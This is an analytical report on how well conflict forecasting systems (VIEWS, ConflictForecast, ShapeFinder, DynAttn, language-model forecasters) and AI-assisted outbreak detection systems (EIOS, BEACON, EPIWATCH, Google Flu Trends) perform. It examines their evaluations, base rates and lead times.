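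A few wars dominate these averages. Nine of the ten largest errors of the "no deaths" rule came from Ethiopia and Ukraine. A model that projected those two wars slightly better than its rivals could rank first even if it was worse everywhere else. At grid level, so many cells have no deaths that predicting none anywhere scored 0.45, the same as the best version of Conflictology, which also uses the death tolls of neighbouring cells.

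Conflictology also led the live contest for both countries and grid cells when PRIO published interim standings in February 2025. For at least half a year, none of the 24 entries did better overall than this rule, which a desk officer could apply with a spreadsheet. Its closest rivals for countries were two statistical models, one of which treats conflict as a series of jumps between states such as peace and war. The standings cover at most seven of the twelve months, so the final order may differ. The organisers planned a separate article on the full results.

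### What past data and live contests can each show

Researchers usually test a model by holding back part of the historical record, such as the latest year, and treating it as the future (Mittermaier 2026, *The role of theory in conflict prediction*). One of the challenge's entries shows how much the type of test can matter. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues 2025) presents a system that forecasts deaths in 13,110 grid cells in Africa and the Middle East. It first estimates whether anyone will die in a cell and, if so, how many. For 2018 to 2023, the system beat the benchmarks with very few exceptions, most clearly in countries that had some violence. In the live standings of February 2025, it was close behind Conflictology.

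Chance is a more likely explanation for this reversal than tuning on the test years, because the team chose the models' settings using data that ended in October 2017, before the first test year. The scores differed very little in absolute terms, although the team's simulations suggest that small differences in score can reflect real differences in quality when nearly all the outcomes are zero.

Past data include more outbreaks than a one-year forecasting contest, which makes it easier to compare models. Suppose a contest covers 130 countries that have been at peace for more than two years, each with the 0.5% monthly risk of an outbreak that Mueller and Rauh found. About 8 outbreaks would occur in a year. If one model predicted three and another predicted five, the difference could easily be luck. Six past years would provide nearly 50 outbreaks, which is still not many but is enough to reveal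 a large difference between models.

The weakness of testing on past data is that the developers know what happened. They can choose inputs that would have helped predict the Arab Spring or the war in Ukraine, even if the software never sees the test years. ConflictForecast's developers report results for 2010 to 2023 but chose some of the model's settings by how well they worked in the first few of those years. This probably makes little difference, since the results do not get worse in later years. But only the forecasts they have published since July 2021 were made before the outcomes were known.

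Tests on past years can also use cleaner data than a working system has. For the challenge's test years, the teams had the Uppsala Conflict Data Program's (UCDP) final figures, while the data for early 2024 were provisional. Entrants in a live contest have to work with provisional data, and they can't quietly discard a bad forecast because the entries are public before the events. Canada's defence ministry and armed forces launched another live contest in 2024, with data and technical advice from VIEWS, and asked entrants for machine-generated explanations as well as forecasts.

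### Newer models

*The geometry of conflict* (Schincariol, 2026) describes ShapeFinder, software that forecasts a conflict by finding earlier wars that developed in a similar way. It treats the deaths in a region as a three-dimensional shape, with longitude, latitude and time as its axes. For each area with deaths in the previous 12 months, it searches the historical record for similar shapes and bases its forecast on what happened next in those cases. It compares two shapes by calculating how much work it would take to rearrange one into the other, as if moving piles of earth. This lets it match a compact conflict with a larger or slower one.

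On the border between Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023, VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 grid cells. ShapeFinder predicted this for 8 cells, and it happened in 7. Schincariol attributes the difference to the fact that most models tend to spread past violence over the surrounding area, and found that ShapeFinder was also more accurate overall. The comparison used an early version of VIEWS, which the team has since replaced. ShapeFinder needs recent deaths to work from, so it cannot warn of a war in a region that has been quiet for a year.

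*Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (Iacus, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a model that uses many more inputs. The model first weights each input, pushing the weights of unhelpful ones towards zero. A small neural network then summarises the recent months, using the attention mechanism found in language models. The last step estimates the chance that nobody dies separately from the number of deaths if somebody does, which suits data with so many zeros. For each month ahead, the model gives an expected death toll and the chance that the toll will reach a threshold of 25 deaths for a country or one for a grid cell.

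Iacus and colleagues found that DynAttn was substantially more accurate than VIEWS and four other models at every forecast horizon from 1 to 12 months, especially for grid cells. The test covered August 2024 to July 2025, almost the same months as the live challenge, but the results came out after those months had passed, so the team could have known what happened while designing the model. They also did not compare DynAttn with a rule like Conflictology, which was ahead of every entry in the live challenge for part of the same period.

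Recent violence in the same place and its spread from neighbouring places account for most of DynAttn's accuracy. Slow-moving conditions such as a country's economy and institutions add little to forecasts for the next few months once the model accounts for recent fighting. *Beyond Closed Doors* (2025), a thesis, tested three general-purpose machine-learning tools on data from VIEWS, ConflictForecast and UCDP, and they matched or slightly beat the existing models. This suggests that better algorithms may not help much, and that large improvements will probably have to come from new kinds of data.

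Background conditions are also weak predictors of how severe a conflict will be. Kushwaha, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven conflict classification exposes weak predictive indicators*, grouped violent events in Africa into chains of related events and described each chain by local conditions, including climate, income, roads and population. Their software sorted the chains into three types. "Major unrest", such as the Boko Haram insurgency, spreads through densely populated areas and can last for decades. "Local conflict" usually stays within one country and lasts from a few months to a year. "Sporadic and spillover events" are small and happen mostly in thinly populated, poor areas.

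Knowing a conflict's type barely helps to predict its death toll. The preprint of *Common indicators hurt armed conflict prediction* (2025) measures this in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. There were about 1.3 bits of uncertainty over whether a conflict's death toll would be low, medium or high, and knowing its type removed less than 0.1 of them. A random forest with the same background data did better than chance, but training it separately on each type usually made it less accurate. Software derived these types from 22 background indicators, so the result may not hold for other distinctions, such as the one between civil wars and wars between states. It suggests that predicting how bad a conflict will get requires data on the fighting itself.

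### The VIEWS forecast for 2026

The top three places on the list PRIO published in December 2025 all had 2026 forecasts far below the rate of killing UCDP had recorded in 2025. The monthly rates below assume that the 2025 counts cover January to October.

| Place | Forecast deaths in 2026 | Per month | Deaths recorded in 2025 | Per month | Forecast rate as a share of 2025 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
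| Ukraine | 28,300 | 2,360 | 59,600 | 5,960 | 40% |
| Palestine/Israel | 7,700 | 640 | 14,000 | 1,400 | 46% |
| Sudan | 4,300 | 360 | 7,200 | 720 | 50% |

The other seven places on the list were Burkina Faso, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Somalia, Pakistan, Syria and Yemen, each with a forecast of between 1,200 and 2,000 deaths. Iran, where a war began in 2026, was not among the ten.

The first row's figure of 28,300 deaths for Ukraine is an average over possible futures, including one in which the war ends, so it does not predict that the war will become 60% less deadly. The same average could come from a 40% chance of another year like 2025 and a 60% chance of immediate peace, or from a war that is certain to continue at a much lower intensity. A ministry planning hospital beds or refugee shelters would need to know which of these the model implies. PRIO also says that VIEWS tends to err on the conservative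 side. The lower figure for the Palestinian territories and Israel partly reflects the Gaza ceasefire of October 2025.

Sudan's forecast more than doubled within a month, probably because the data by then included the violence around the fall of El Fasher. The update was useful to anyone planning for 2026, but it came after the city had fallen.

VIEWS correctly named six of the ten deadliest countries in 2023 and seven of the ten in 2024. PRIO calls this a strong record. That is hard to judge without knowing how many countries a much simpler method, such as repeating the previous year's list, would have got right, and PRIO's announcement doesn't include this comparison. Wars that kill thousands of people rarely end within months, so repeating the list would probably work quite well. Governments also most needed warnings about the three or four countries that VIEWS missed each year.

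### Continuing wars and new ones

Mueller and colleagues compared ConflictForecast's predictions of deaths per head over the next three months with those of a no-change model. ConflictForecast had the smaller error overall. Where violence turned out to be moderate, its average error was about half that of the no-change model, and where violence was extreme, it was 11% smaller. Where there was little or no violence, its error was nearly four times that of the no-change model, because its makers had designed it to catch escalations and it often predicted deaths that did not occur. This breakdown somewhat overstates the model's skill in violent cases, because it groups cases by what happened afterwards, and any model that leans towards predicting more violence will score well in the cases that turned out violent.

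New conflicts are much harder to forecast, especially after a long peace. ConflictForecast can catch half of all onsets of armed conflict within the next 12 months, with more than 80% of its warnings correct. Many of these onsets occur in countries where fighting has only recently died down. In countries that have had more than five years of peace, only about 20% of its warnings are correct, even at a setting that catches just 20% of the onsets. Out of 100 such onsets, the system would catch 20, miss 80 and raise about 80 false alarms.

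Part of the drop comes from the rarity of these onsets, and the rest comes from losing the best predictor, recent violence. Being right in one alert out of five is an achievement when the base rate is only a few per cent, and it is accurate enough to justify an inexpensive response. But a government that relied on the system for warning of every new war would be unprepared for most of them.

Models also predict where violence is likely better than they predict when it will start, as Mittermaier and colleagues point out. Poverty, weak institutions and a history of war identify the countries at risk, but they change so slowly that they look much the same in the month before a war as five years earlier. Data that change from month to month, other than data on violence itself, are often missing or arrive too late.

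News is one of the few sources that can fill this gap. ConflictForecast has a second version that uses only news topics and population, with no record of past deaths. It is worse on average, but for countries with long periods of peace it comes closer to the full model, and it can do better when users want only a handful of the strongest warnings. It also catches more escalations, 82% compared with 71% for the full model. But it makes many more mistakes about countries where the level of violence stays the same, getting 52% of these cases right compared with 87% for the full model. Over about 13 years of test data, the news-only version caught about 150 more escalations and misjudged about 7,500 more stable cases, or roughly 50 extra mistakes for each extra escalation caught.

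## Language models as conflict forecasters

VIEWS and similar systems learn from tables of past events. A language model can read the news directly and estimate the probability of any event described in a sentence. This could help most with new wars, where the statistical models are weakest.

### How a language model makes a forecast

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs 65 bots that mostly follow the same simple procedure. A bot searches the web for recent news about a question, then writes a prompt of about 30 lines for a language model. The prompt contains the question, background, the exact rules for settling the answer, a summary of the news and the date. It also includes instructions to note how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one way the answer could be no and one way it could be yes, along with a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. The model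 finishes with a probability. The bot does this five times and submits a combination of the results, since the same model can answer the same prompt differently.

Researchers call the material supplied with the question an evidence bundle. It can contain news, counts of violent events or the forecasts of other models. Giving the model more time to reason seems to improve its forecasts. Metaculus ran eight pairs of bots that differed only in reasoning time, and the bot that reasoned for longer scored higher in every pair. The choice of news search service made no clear difference.

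### Why past wars are a poor test

A statistical model can be trained on data that ends in 2021 and then tested on 2022. But text up to 2025 includes accounts of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, so if a language model trained on it correctly "forecasts" the invasion, that may just be memory. Retraining a large model for every test date would cost far too much. Instructing a model to pretend it doesn't know the outcome does not work reliably, according to a study cited in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026).

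The safest way to test a language model is on events that happen after its training data end. This leaves few cases, especially of new wars, and the model is usually out of date by the time enough have accumulated.

### A test in 22 countries

Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, asked whether language models forecast less accurately for wars that the media neglect. Between January 2020 and February 2026, English-language outlets published 0.29 articles per violent event in Myanmar and 63.9 per event in Israel, a 224-fold gap, the widest among the 22 countries in the study.

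The task was to predict whether deaths in the next 30 days would be more than 30% above their recent level. The test used the latest 40% of months in each country, which gave 660 cases, including 132 escalations. Nemkova gave two language models, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o, only the country's name and the dates. She compared them with a logistic regression, a simple statistical method that turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability. The regression used eleven measures of violence over the previous 30 days, such as total deaths and whether the trend was rising, but not the country's name.

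The main measure, F1, combines precision with the share of escalations caught. It equals twice the number of escalations caught, divided by the sum of alerts and escalations. The counts below follow from Nemkova's published precision and catch rates.

| Forecaster | Escalations caught (of 132) | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" every time | 132 | 528 | 20% | 0.33 |
| "Yes" if deaths are already rising fast | 43 | 106 | 29% | 0.31 |
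| Logistic regression | 78 | 178 | 30% | 0.40 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 110 | 346 | 24% | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o | 68 | 205 | 25% | 0.33 |

The regression beat both language models overall, but it was not very good either. Only 30% of its alerts were right, compared with the 20% that would have been right if it had flagged every case, since 20% of all cases were escalations. GPT-4o did no better than predicting escalation every time.

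Nemkova concludes that the language models put countries into categories instead of forecasting. Llama predicted an escalation in all 210 cases from the seven countries with the least media coverage. GPT-4o predicted none in the 120 cases from Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, so it missed all five that occurred, including the one in Israel in October 2023. Media coverage explains only part of this pattern. Llama also predicted an escalation every month in Israel, the country with the most coverage, and GPT-4o never predicted one in Ethiopia, which had eleven escalations.

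The main test also gave the models no data on trends in violence. A forecaster who knows only a country's name and the date can hardly do better than give the same answer every month. Nemkova's second test is more informative because it added the number of violent events in each of three earlier months. Both models did worse overall, with Llama's F1 falling from 0.37 to 0.25 and GPT-4o's from 0.33 to 0.17. The extra data improved both models' scores in Myanmar, but with it both missed all seven escalations in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

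Even this comparison gave the regression an advantage. It used more recent data, including death counts, and was trained on 968 earlier cases to identify what tends to precede an escalation, while the language models were given three numbers and no examples. A fairer test would give them the same eleven inputs and some cases with known outcomes. Both language models date from 2024, and Nemkova cautions that newer models, or models that reason at length before answering, may behave differently.

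### Asking a model to check its own forecast

In *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?*, Nemkova and Indukuri (2026) gave the same two models much more evidence, including conflict statistics, social and economic indicators, and the forecasts of two machine-learning models. The task was to predict escalation within 14 days in 310 cases from Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine.

The researchers varied what happened after the first forecast. In some versions, the model reconsidered its answer, with or without a list of questions to guide it. In others, it also had to name its main source of uncertainty, such as conflicting sources or outdated evidence. In the most elaborate version, the model was then given an instruction suited to that problem, such as to compare conflicting sources one by one. These are the results for Llama, compared with a forecaster who always says yes.

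| Version | Escalations caught (of 65) | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Single forecast | 25 | 0.278 |
| Free reflection | 33 | 0.297 |
| Reflection guided by questions | 33 | 0.296 |
| Names the uncertainty, always gets the same instruction | 33 | 0.304 |
| Gets an instruction for a randomly chosen type of uncertainty | 38 | 0.338 |
| Names the uncertainty, gets the matching instruction | 44 | 0.379 |
| "Yes" every time | 65 | 0.347 |

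Matching the instruction to the problem worked best, but a random instruction produced more than half the improvement. The gain from the first version to the best one was statistically significant on one test but not on another. Only the best version did better than always answering yes. With GPT-4o, random instructions did slightly better than matching ones. In 300 further cases from twelve other countries, neither guided reflection nor matching instructions did significantly better than a single forecast.

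The probabilities were even less useful. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. After the researchers rescaled the models' stated confidence into probabilities, every version scored about 0.166. A forecaster who gave the overall rate of escalation, 21%, in every case would get the same score. A ministry deciding whether the risk justified a response would therefore have learned almost nothing from these probabilities about which cases were dangerous.

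One reason may be that the instructions gave the model no way to get new information. When it identified a lack of evidence, it could only reason further about what it already had. Metaculus's bots, by contrast, start with a search.

### The first days of the 2026 Iran war

Li and colleagues tested newer models on a war that began after their training data ended. They chose 11 moments between 27 February 2026, the day before American and Israeli forces attacked Iran, and 6 March. For these moments they wrote 42 questions with checkable answers, such as whether Gulf states would become targets. They gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a large collection of news from 12 outlets and had each model answer every question once.

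Just before the war, most of the models rated open conflict as likely, but their interpretations of the American build-up differed. Claude's analysis was that so large a deployment had become hard to reverse, while GPT-5.4's treated it mainly as a way to get a better deal. Gartzke's theory predicts that build-ups will be hard to interpret, because a state that is bluffing can make the same preparations as one that will attack.

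The study scores each answer as 1 minus the gap between the probability and the outcome. The models averaged 0.72, compared with 0.50 for answering 50% every time. They did best on energy and trade, at 0.79, and worse on the war's spread to other countries and on Iran's leadership, both at 0.67. On 3 March they all rated it likely that the war would draw in more countries, and their average score on the three questions for that date was only 0.55.

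The 0.72 score is hard to interpret because Li and colleagues did not put the questions to human forecasters, and some of the questions had fairly obvious answers, such as whether attacks on oil tankers could make oil prices volatile. The score also rewards overconfidence. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 70% scores 0.58 on average, while one who says 100% scores 0.70.

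Later news also seems to have leaked into the prompts. One question, set on 28 February, was whether Iran would retaliate for the strikes. Claude's answer included the news that Iran had already fired missiles at American bases in five countries. It also included the appointment of Mojtaba Khamenei as supreme leader, which the study dates to 3 March. A likely cause is that news sites updated their articles and the researchers' software copied the later versions. The same thing could happen in any test that uses archived web pages, even if the model's training data contain no later news.

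### AI against professional forecasters

Forecasting tournaments avoid leakage by asking about the future. In Metaculus's tournament of January to April 2026, a team of the ten best bots competed with ten professional forecasters on 99 questions. For a yes-or-no question, the score is

100 × ln(*b* / *p*)

where *b* and *p* are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to what actually happened. In four tournaments between mid-2024 and mid-2025, the bots' average score ranged from −8.9 to −20.0. In 2026 it was −1.25, too close to zero to show that the professionals were really better. Where the professionals gave the actual outcome 60%, a score of −20 would mean that the bots gave it 49%, and a score of −1.25 that they gave it just over 59%.

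Individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot. They had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other, while the bots had an hour and a half. Most of the leading bots used GPT-5.4, which newer models have since overtaken, so the best bots may now be ahead of the professionals.

It is less clear how well this carries over to conflict. The tournament included geopolitics, but Metaculus's analysis does not give scores by topic, and many questions were about subjects such as Tesla's sales or the price of petrol, which get far more news coverage than a district in South Sudan. ForecastBench, a non-profit that tests general-purpose models, is more relevant because, according to The Economist, it uses ACLED's conflict data. Its 2024 paper found that language models did much worse than expert forecasters, but that result is too old to describe current models.

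Tournament questions differ from conflict forecasting most in their base rates. About a third of the tournament's yes-or-no questions had the answer yes, while a new conflict begins in about 0.5% of months in countries long at peace. Suppose a bot gives every such country a 3% risk. In a month with no new conflict, it would score only 2.5 points below a professional who forecasts 0.5%, a small gap in a tournament. But a ministry that relies on the bot and sends mediators whenever the risk is above 2.5% would send them to every one of these countries. A bot can therefore match professionals on general questions and still predict poorly where the next war will start.

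### RAND's forecast for Iran

In February 2026 RAND completed Integrated Strategic Forecasting, a system that gave Iran's government a 20% chance of falling by the end of the year. The estimate was unvetted and used no classified intelligence. It was higher than many experts would have given, according to The Economist. Anthony Vassalo, who heads RAND's work on prediction technology, calls the system "the better crystal ball" that policymakers have long wanted.

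RAND and Metaculus have published a method with the same name, although it is not clear how closely the AI system follows it. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, by Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman, combines scenario planning, which describes possible futures without saying how likely they are, with crowd forecasting, which gives probabilities but only for narrow questions. It has five steps:

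1. The team agrees on the topic, the time frame and who will use the results.
2. Experts write scenarios and break each one down into driving forces and observable signs. They turn the signs into questions with clear answers and keep those whose answers would tell them the most.
3. The team arranges the questions on a map that links them to the driving forces.
4. Forecasters give probabilities, which the team feeds back into the scenarios. A surprising answer prompts a review of the assumptions.
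5. The team briefs policymakers, and the cycle starts again.

In a scenario where Iran's government falls, for example, one driving force might be the loyalty of the security forces, and a question might be whether a senior commander will defect by a certain date. This would give an official a specific event to watch for, which a 20% forecast alone does not. RAND says the crowd-forecasting programme behind the paper has since closed.

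Iran's government was still in power on 20 August 2026, when the Atlantic Council's *Why Iran has not folded yet* (2026) appeared. The question cannot resolve as no until the year ends. Gamblers were more sceptical than RAND's system that the government would fall. Arab News' *How long can Iran's regime fight on?* (2026) reports that on the betting site Polymarket, the chance of it falling by the end of 2027 dropped from 55% on the first day of the war to 13% in early June. The chance of it falling by the end of 2026 cannot have been above 13% at that point, because the later deadline includes the earlier one.

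The outcome will be weak evidence of which forecast was better. On Metaculus's scale, a forecast of 20% would score about 8 points worse than one of 13% if the government survives the year, and 43 points better if it falls. Both results are quite possible under either probability, so judging RAND's system would require its record on many questions.

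## Outbreak detection from news, clinics and official reports

Outbreak alerts should be much easier to evaluate than forecasts of war, because staff can verify them within days. Yet Martín-Sánchez, Esquevin and colleagues (2026) note in *Design and implementation of an evaluation framework* that few people have evaluated EIOS, WHO's outbreak detection system. Existing evaluations usually lack at least one of three figures: how many outbreaks the system catches, how much earlier it catches them, and how many false alarms it raises.

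### How software turns articles into signals

Event-based surveillance starts with a list of sources. EIOS drew on more than 13,000 of them during the Covid-19 pandemic, according to *The World Health Organization's public health intelligence activities during the COVID-19 pandemic*. Such lists go out of date. The Robert Koch Institute (RKI), Germany's public health institute, relied on 56 EIOS sources in 2023, but only 35 were active. Another 16 had supplied no articles, but EIOS did not mark them as inactive, so an officer who sees no news from a region cannot tell whether it has no outbreaks or its sources have stopped working.

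The software then removes duplicates. For *Global Variations in Event-Based Surveillance for Disease Outbreak Detection* (2022), Ganser, Thiébaut and Buckeridge collected 31,796 flu reports from HealthMap, a system at Boston Children's Hospital that feeds both EIOS and BEACON. They used the reports' identification numbers to find duplicates, which made up more than a quarter of the total. That method misses a story that a second newspaper has rewritten. A looser method catches the rewritten story but may also merge two separate outbreaks of the same disease.

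The software then sorts articles into categories. EIOS uses more than 600, according to *Epidemic intelligence data of Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever, European Region, 2012 to 2022*. An analyst can see which words put an article in a category, but a word rule can miss a "mystery illness" that the reporter describes in unexpected terms. The software must also work out where the outbreak is, because a Kenyan newspaper may be writing about one in Uganda.

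*EpiGIS pro* describes a system in which Claude 3 Haiku, a small language model from 2024, extracts the disease, the place, and any case and death counts from an article. The model also rates severity from "low" to "critical", based on case counts and official declarations. This works for a large epidemic, but the first article about a new disease would probably get a low rating because it is likely to mention only a handful of patients and no declaration.

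The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which helped build EIOS, uses several language models together to reduce mistakes. In *An Epidemiological Knowledge Graph* (2025), the models extract details such as the disease, country, date and number of cases from WHO's published outbreak reports. Suppose three models each get a number wrong one time in ten, and the system accepts any number that at least two of them produce. If their mistakes were independent, it would accept a wrong number less than 3% of the time, but in practice an ambiguous sentence is likely to cause errors in all three.

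### EIOS, BEACON and EPIWATCH

By the end of 2025, 120 countries were using EIOS, according to WHO's *Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources*. Each team sets up its own "boards", which are saved filters for sources, topics, places and languages, so two countries can use EIOS and see almost none of the same articles.

At RKI, an officer reads the board every weekday morning and selects a signal if it meets any of five criteria. Four come from the International Health Regulations: a serious effect on public health, an unusual event, a risk of international spread, and a risk of travel or trade restrictions. The fifth is strong media interest in Germany. The officer checks the signal against official sources and makes a first assessment, and the whole team decides at a daily meeting whether to report it to the health ministry.

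Users received version 2.0 of EIOS in late September 2025, and WHO officially launched it on 13 October. It is unclear how much of its work AI now does. Before the launch, WHO promised on its *eios collaboration* page that a multilingual interface would come first and advanced AI analysis in later releases. But Health Tech World's *WHO upgrades public health intelligence system* lists automated signal detection and the transcription and translation of radio broadcasts among the new features. The EIOS evaluations described below all used data from earlier versions.

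BEACON works more like a news agency, in that one editorial team decides what to publish and every reader gets the same reports. It published 2,169 reports in its first year, about six a day, on outbreaks in 169 countries. Its language model, PandemIQ Llama, was trained on about 5.7 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of epidemiological text in 31 languages, according to Kennedy. BEACON's analysts cover 21 languages, according to Boston 25 News' *'Translates into lives saved'* (2026), so at least ten of the model's languages have no analyst who can read them. The analysts check signals mostly by searching online and sometimes by talking to people in the region. Searching online is the weaker check because several websites may have copied the same rumour.

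EPIWATCH is closer to BEACON than to EIOS, because its own analysts review the reports its AI picks out. Its researchers have worked on a scoring method that uses features such as an unusual strain or an unexpected location to judge whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. None of the evaluations below measured how many outbreaks BEACON or EPIWATCH catches. The EU's disease-control agency, ECDC, will introduce another system, a multilingual platform called Epi+, in nine pilot countries in 2027, according to its *Preparations continue for rollout of new public health surveillance platform* (2026).

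### Google Flu Trends and the first Covid-19 alerts

Google launched Flu Trends in 2008 to estimate flu levels from people's searches. Its engineers compared about 50 million common queries with official US figures on doctor visits for flu-like illness, and kept the 45 that matched best. The official figures took a week or two to appear, while Google's estimates were almost immediate.

Flu Trends underestimated the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic. In the winter of 2012–13, its estimates were about double the official figures. David Lazer and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2014 that it had overestimated flu in 100 of 108 weeks. Projecting forward the official figures from a few weeks earlier gave more accurate estimates, much as Conflictology did better than complex models of war. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

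The failure had several causes. Google had 50 million queries to choose from, so some matched the flu season only because they also peak in winter, such as searches about high-school basketball. Alarming news led healthy people to search for symptoms. Google also kept changing its search engine, for instance by suggesting related queries, and this changed what people typed.

The first alerts about Covid-19 came from services that monitor written reports rather than search counts. On 30 December 2019, notices from Wuhan's health authorities about pneumonia of unknown cause leaked onto Chinese social media. HealthMap sent an automatic alert late that evening, Boston time, and rated its seriousness 3 out of 5. About half an hour later, ProMED, an email service edited by experts, sent a more detailed notice. An epidemiologist in New York had started writing it before HealthMap's alert appeared.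 BlueDot, a Canadian company, warned its clients on 31 December. That day, Wuhan's health commission announced 27 cases, seven of them severe, and said it had found no clear evidence of spread between people.

The software was about as fast as the human experts and at most a day ahead of the official announcement. The first known patients had fallen ill in early December, so all the alerts came several weeks into the outbreak.

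Someone reading the alerts on 31 December could have concluded that doctors in Wuhan, a city of 11 million people, could not identify the cause of a cluster of severe pneumonia, and that many of the patients had links to a seafood market. This was enough to justify measures that took little effort, such as asking China for samples and telling hospitals to ask pneumonia patients whether they had been to Wuhan. BlueDot also used airline data to rank the places travellers from Wuhan were most likely to go. Bangkok ranked first, and Thailand confirmed the first case outside China on 13 January. But the alerts did not show that a pandemic was coming, and China did not confirm until 20 January that the virus was spreading between people.

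### What evaluations have measured

Four evaluations have tested EIOS against different standards. Ganser and colleagues compared EIOS and HealthMap with laboratory counts of seasonal flu in 24 countries between 2013 and 2019. Martín-Sánchez and colleagues evaluated RKI's own use of EIOS over two weeks in July 2023 by comparing its 56 sources with a list of more than 1,000. *Event-based surveillance in Republic of Korea* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared events that Korea's disease-control agency found through EIOS with WHO's official postings between June and October 2023. The Pan American Health Organization, WHO's office for the Americas, looked at 17 countries before and after it trained their staff to use EIOS (PAHO, 2025).

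| Evaluation | Standard of comparison | Share caught | Lead time | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ganser and colleagues | Laboratory counts of flu | 175 of 238 outbreaks at some point, 22 within two weeks of the start | None in most cases | Between 0% and 100% of flagged outbreaks were real, depending on the country and system |
| Martín-Sánchez and colleagues | Signals that the team reported | 15 of 20 with the short list, 16 of 20 with the long one | Long list half a day ahead of the short one | 76 articles to read per signal with the short list, about 2,200 with the long one |
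| Kim and colleagues | WHO's postings | 15 of 20 events, 7 of them learned from WHO | 20 days on average, for 8 events | Not measured |
| PAHO | The same countries before training | Not measured | Reporting 3 to 8 days faster in three groups of users | Not measured |

RKI's results support its short list. The long list would have added one signal in two weeks but required reading about 34,400 more articles. At ten seconds per article, the officer's morning reading would have grown from about 20 minutes to nearly 10 hours. If cases double every week, starting a response half a day earlier reduces them by only about 5%. Software that could reliably reduce the long list to a hundred articles would remove almost all of the extra reading, but the evaluation did not test this.

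The figures of 15 and 16 out of 20 are less reliable than they look. With so few signals, the true rate for the short list could be anywhere from about 53% to 88%. A signal counted as caught if it appeared in any article on the board, even if the officer didn't notice it. The 20 signals were those in the team's own reports, so an outbreak the team never reported could not count as a miss. Four of the 20 appeared only in restricted official channels, such as the EU's warning system, so web searches that day could not have found them.

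Ganser and colleagues used a harder test, checking EIOS against laboratory counts, which exist whether or not anyone has written about the outbreak. An algorithm that looks for sudden changes in the weekly number of reports eventually found nearly three-quarters of the flu outbreaks, but only 9% within two weeks of the start. In 15 of the 24 countries, EIOS's alerts came, on average, more than halfway through the outbreak.

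However, this tests the number of reports, not their content. Newspapers expect flu every winter and write most about it once hospitals are full. A single article about an unexplained pneumonia would hardly change the weekly count, but an analyst who read it might act immediately. The result is a good reason not to rely on article counts, which have some of the same problems as search counts, but it is weaker evidence about systems in which people read the articles.

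PAHO's evaluation is the only one of the four to look at what happens when countries adopt EIOS. The share of health events that national authorities were the first to report rose from 68% before training to 85% in the following year. It fell in countries that used EIOS little or not at all. This suggests that the system helps, but the percentages imply that there were only four frequent users and two countries that did not use it at all. Countries also chose how much to use EIOS, and those with better-staffed health ministries may have used it more and improved for other reasons.

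Reporting times fell less in countries that used EIOS frequently (from 14 days to 11) than in those that used it only occasionally (from 13 days to 7), which is not what one would expect if EIOS were the cause. The Covid-19 pandemic, which overlapped with the training, also gave every country a reason to improve its surveillance. A stronger design would train countries in a random order and compare those already trained with those still waiting.

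### Evidence on newer AI tools

Research on language models has mostly measured how quickly they summarise what is already known. The Joint Research Centre's *AI can improve disease surveillance in Europe, but human oversight remains essential* (2026) announced exploratory research in which AI helped combine scattered information about outbreaks faster than manual review. The Centre's report *The Digital Health Perspectives*, published six weeks earlier, describes several prototypes, including models fine-tuned on EIOS data and software that retrieves passages from WHO reports to write an account of an outbreak. It also warns that language models invent facts. Neither document's summary gives figures for lead time, sensitivity or false alarms.

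A randomised trial in Japan tested whether a language model saved time on a similar task. Five experienced reviewers extracted data from research articles on mpox, with and without OpenAI's o3 model. *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews* reports that they took 27.5 minutes on average with the model and 34.5 minutes without it. With only 20 tasks, the difference could have been due to chance.

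Users in the field describe larger gains. An official at WHO's Africa office said that an Ebola situation report now takes an hour with AI instead of a working day, according to Antena 3's *Cum ajută Inteligența Artificială în lupta cu bolile grave*, a Romanian news report. The time saved could free staff for other work during a known outbreak. It would help analysts detect a new one sooner only if they already had the relevant article and had been too busy to read it.

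Villanueva-Miranda, Xiao and Xie (2025) reviewed 67 studies in *Artificial intelligence in early warning systems for infectious disease surveillance* and list earlier detection and more accurate prediction as major benefits. Their summary of the results gives no average lead time, sensitivity or false alarm rate. They searched only one database, and their selection figures are inconsistent, because excluding 223 of 297 articles leaves 74, not 67. The review is useful as a catalogue of methods, but a health ministry could not use it to estimate how many days earlier a system would detect an outbreak.

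### Lead time counted after the fact

The most impressive figure in the table is Korea's 20-day lead over WHO. Kim and colleagues calculated it by looking up when the Korean agency had first recorded events that WHO had posted. The leads ranged from 5 days for bird flu in China to 41 days for dengue in Chad.

The average lead covers only the eight events that Korea found first. The comparison included twelve other events that WHO posted. Korea learned of seven of these from WHO and did not classify the other five as events, perhaps because they posed little risk to Korea. The average falls to about 11 days if the seven are counted as a lead of zero, and to 8 if all twelve are.

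The Korean agency also recorded 425 events in those five months, and only 15 of them matched a WHO posting. The others may have been real outbreaks too small for WHO to post, updates on outbreaks already known, or false alarms. Kim and colleagues did not determine how many fell into each group, and the 20 days describe the system's performance on about 2% of the events.

The choice of end date matters as much as the choice of events. WHO often checks a report with the government concerned before posting it, so by the time it posts, WHO may have known about the outbreak for weeks. The longer WHO takes to post, the larger Korea's lead appears, even if Korea detects outbreaks no sooner. A better end date would be the day someone who could respond first learned of the outbreak.

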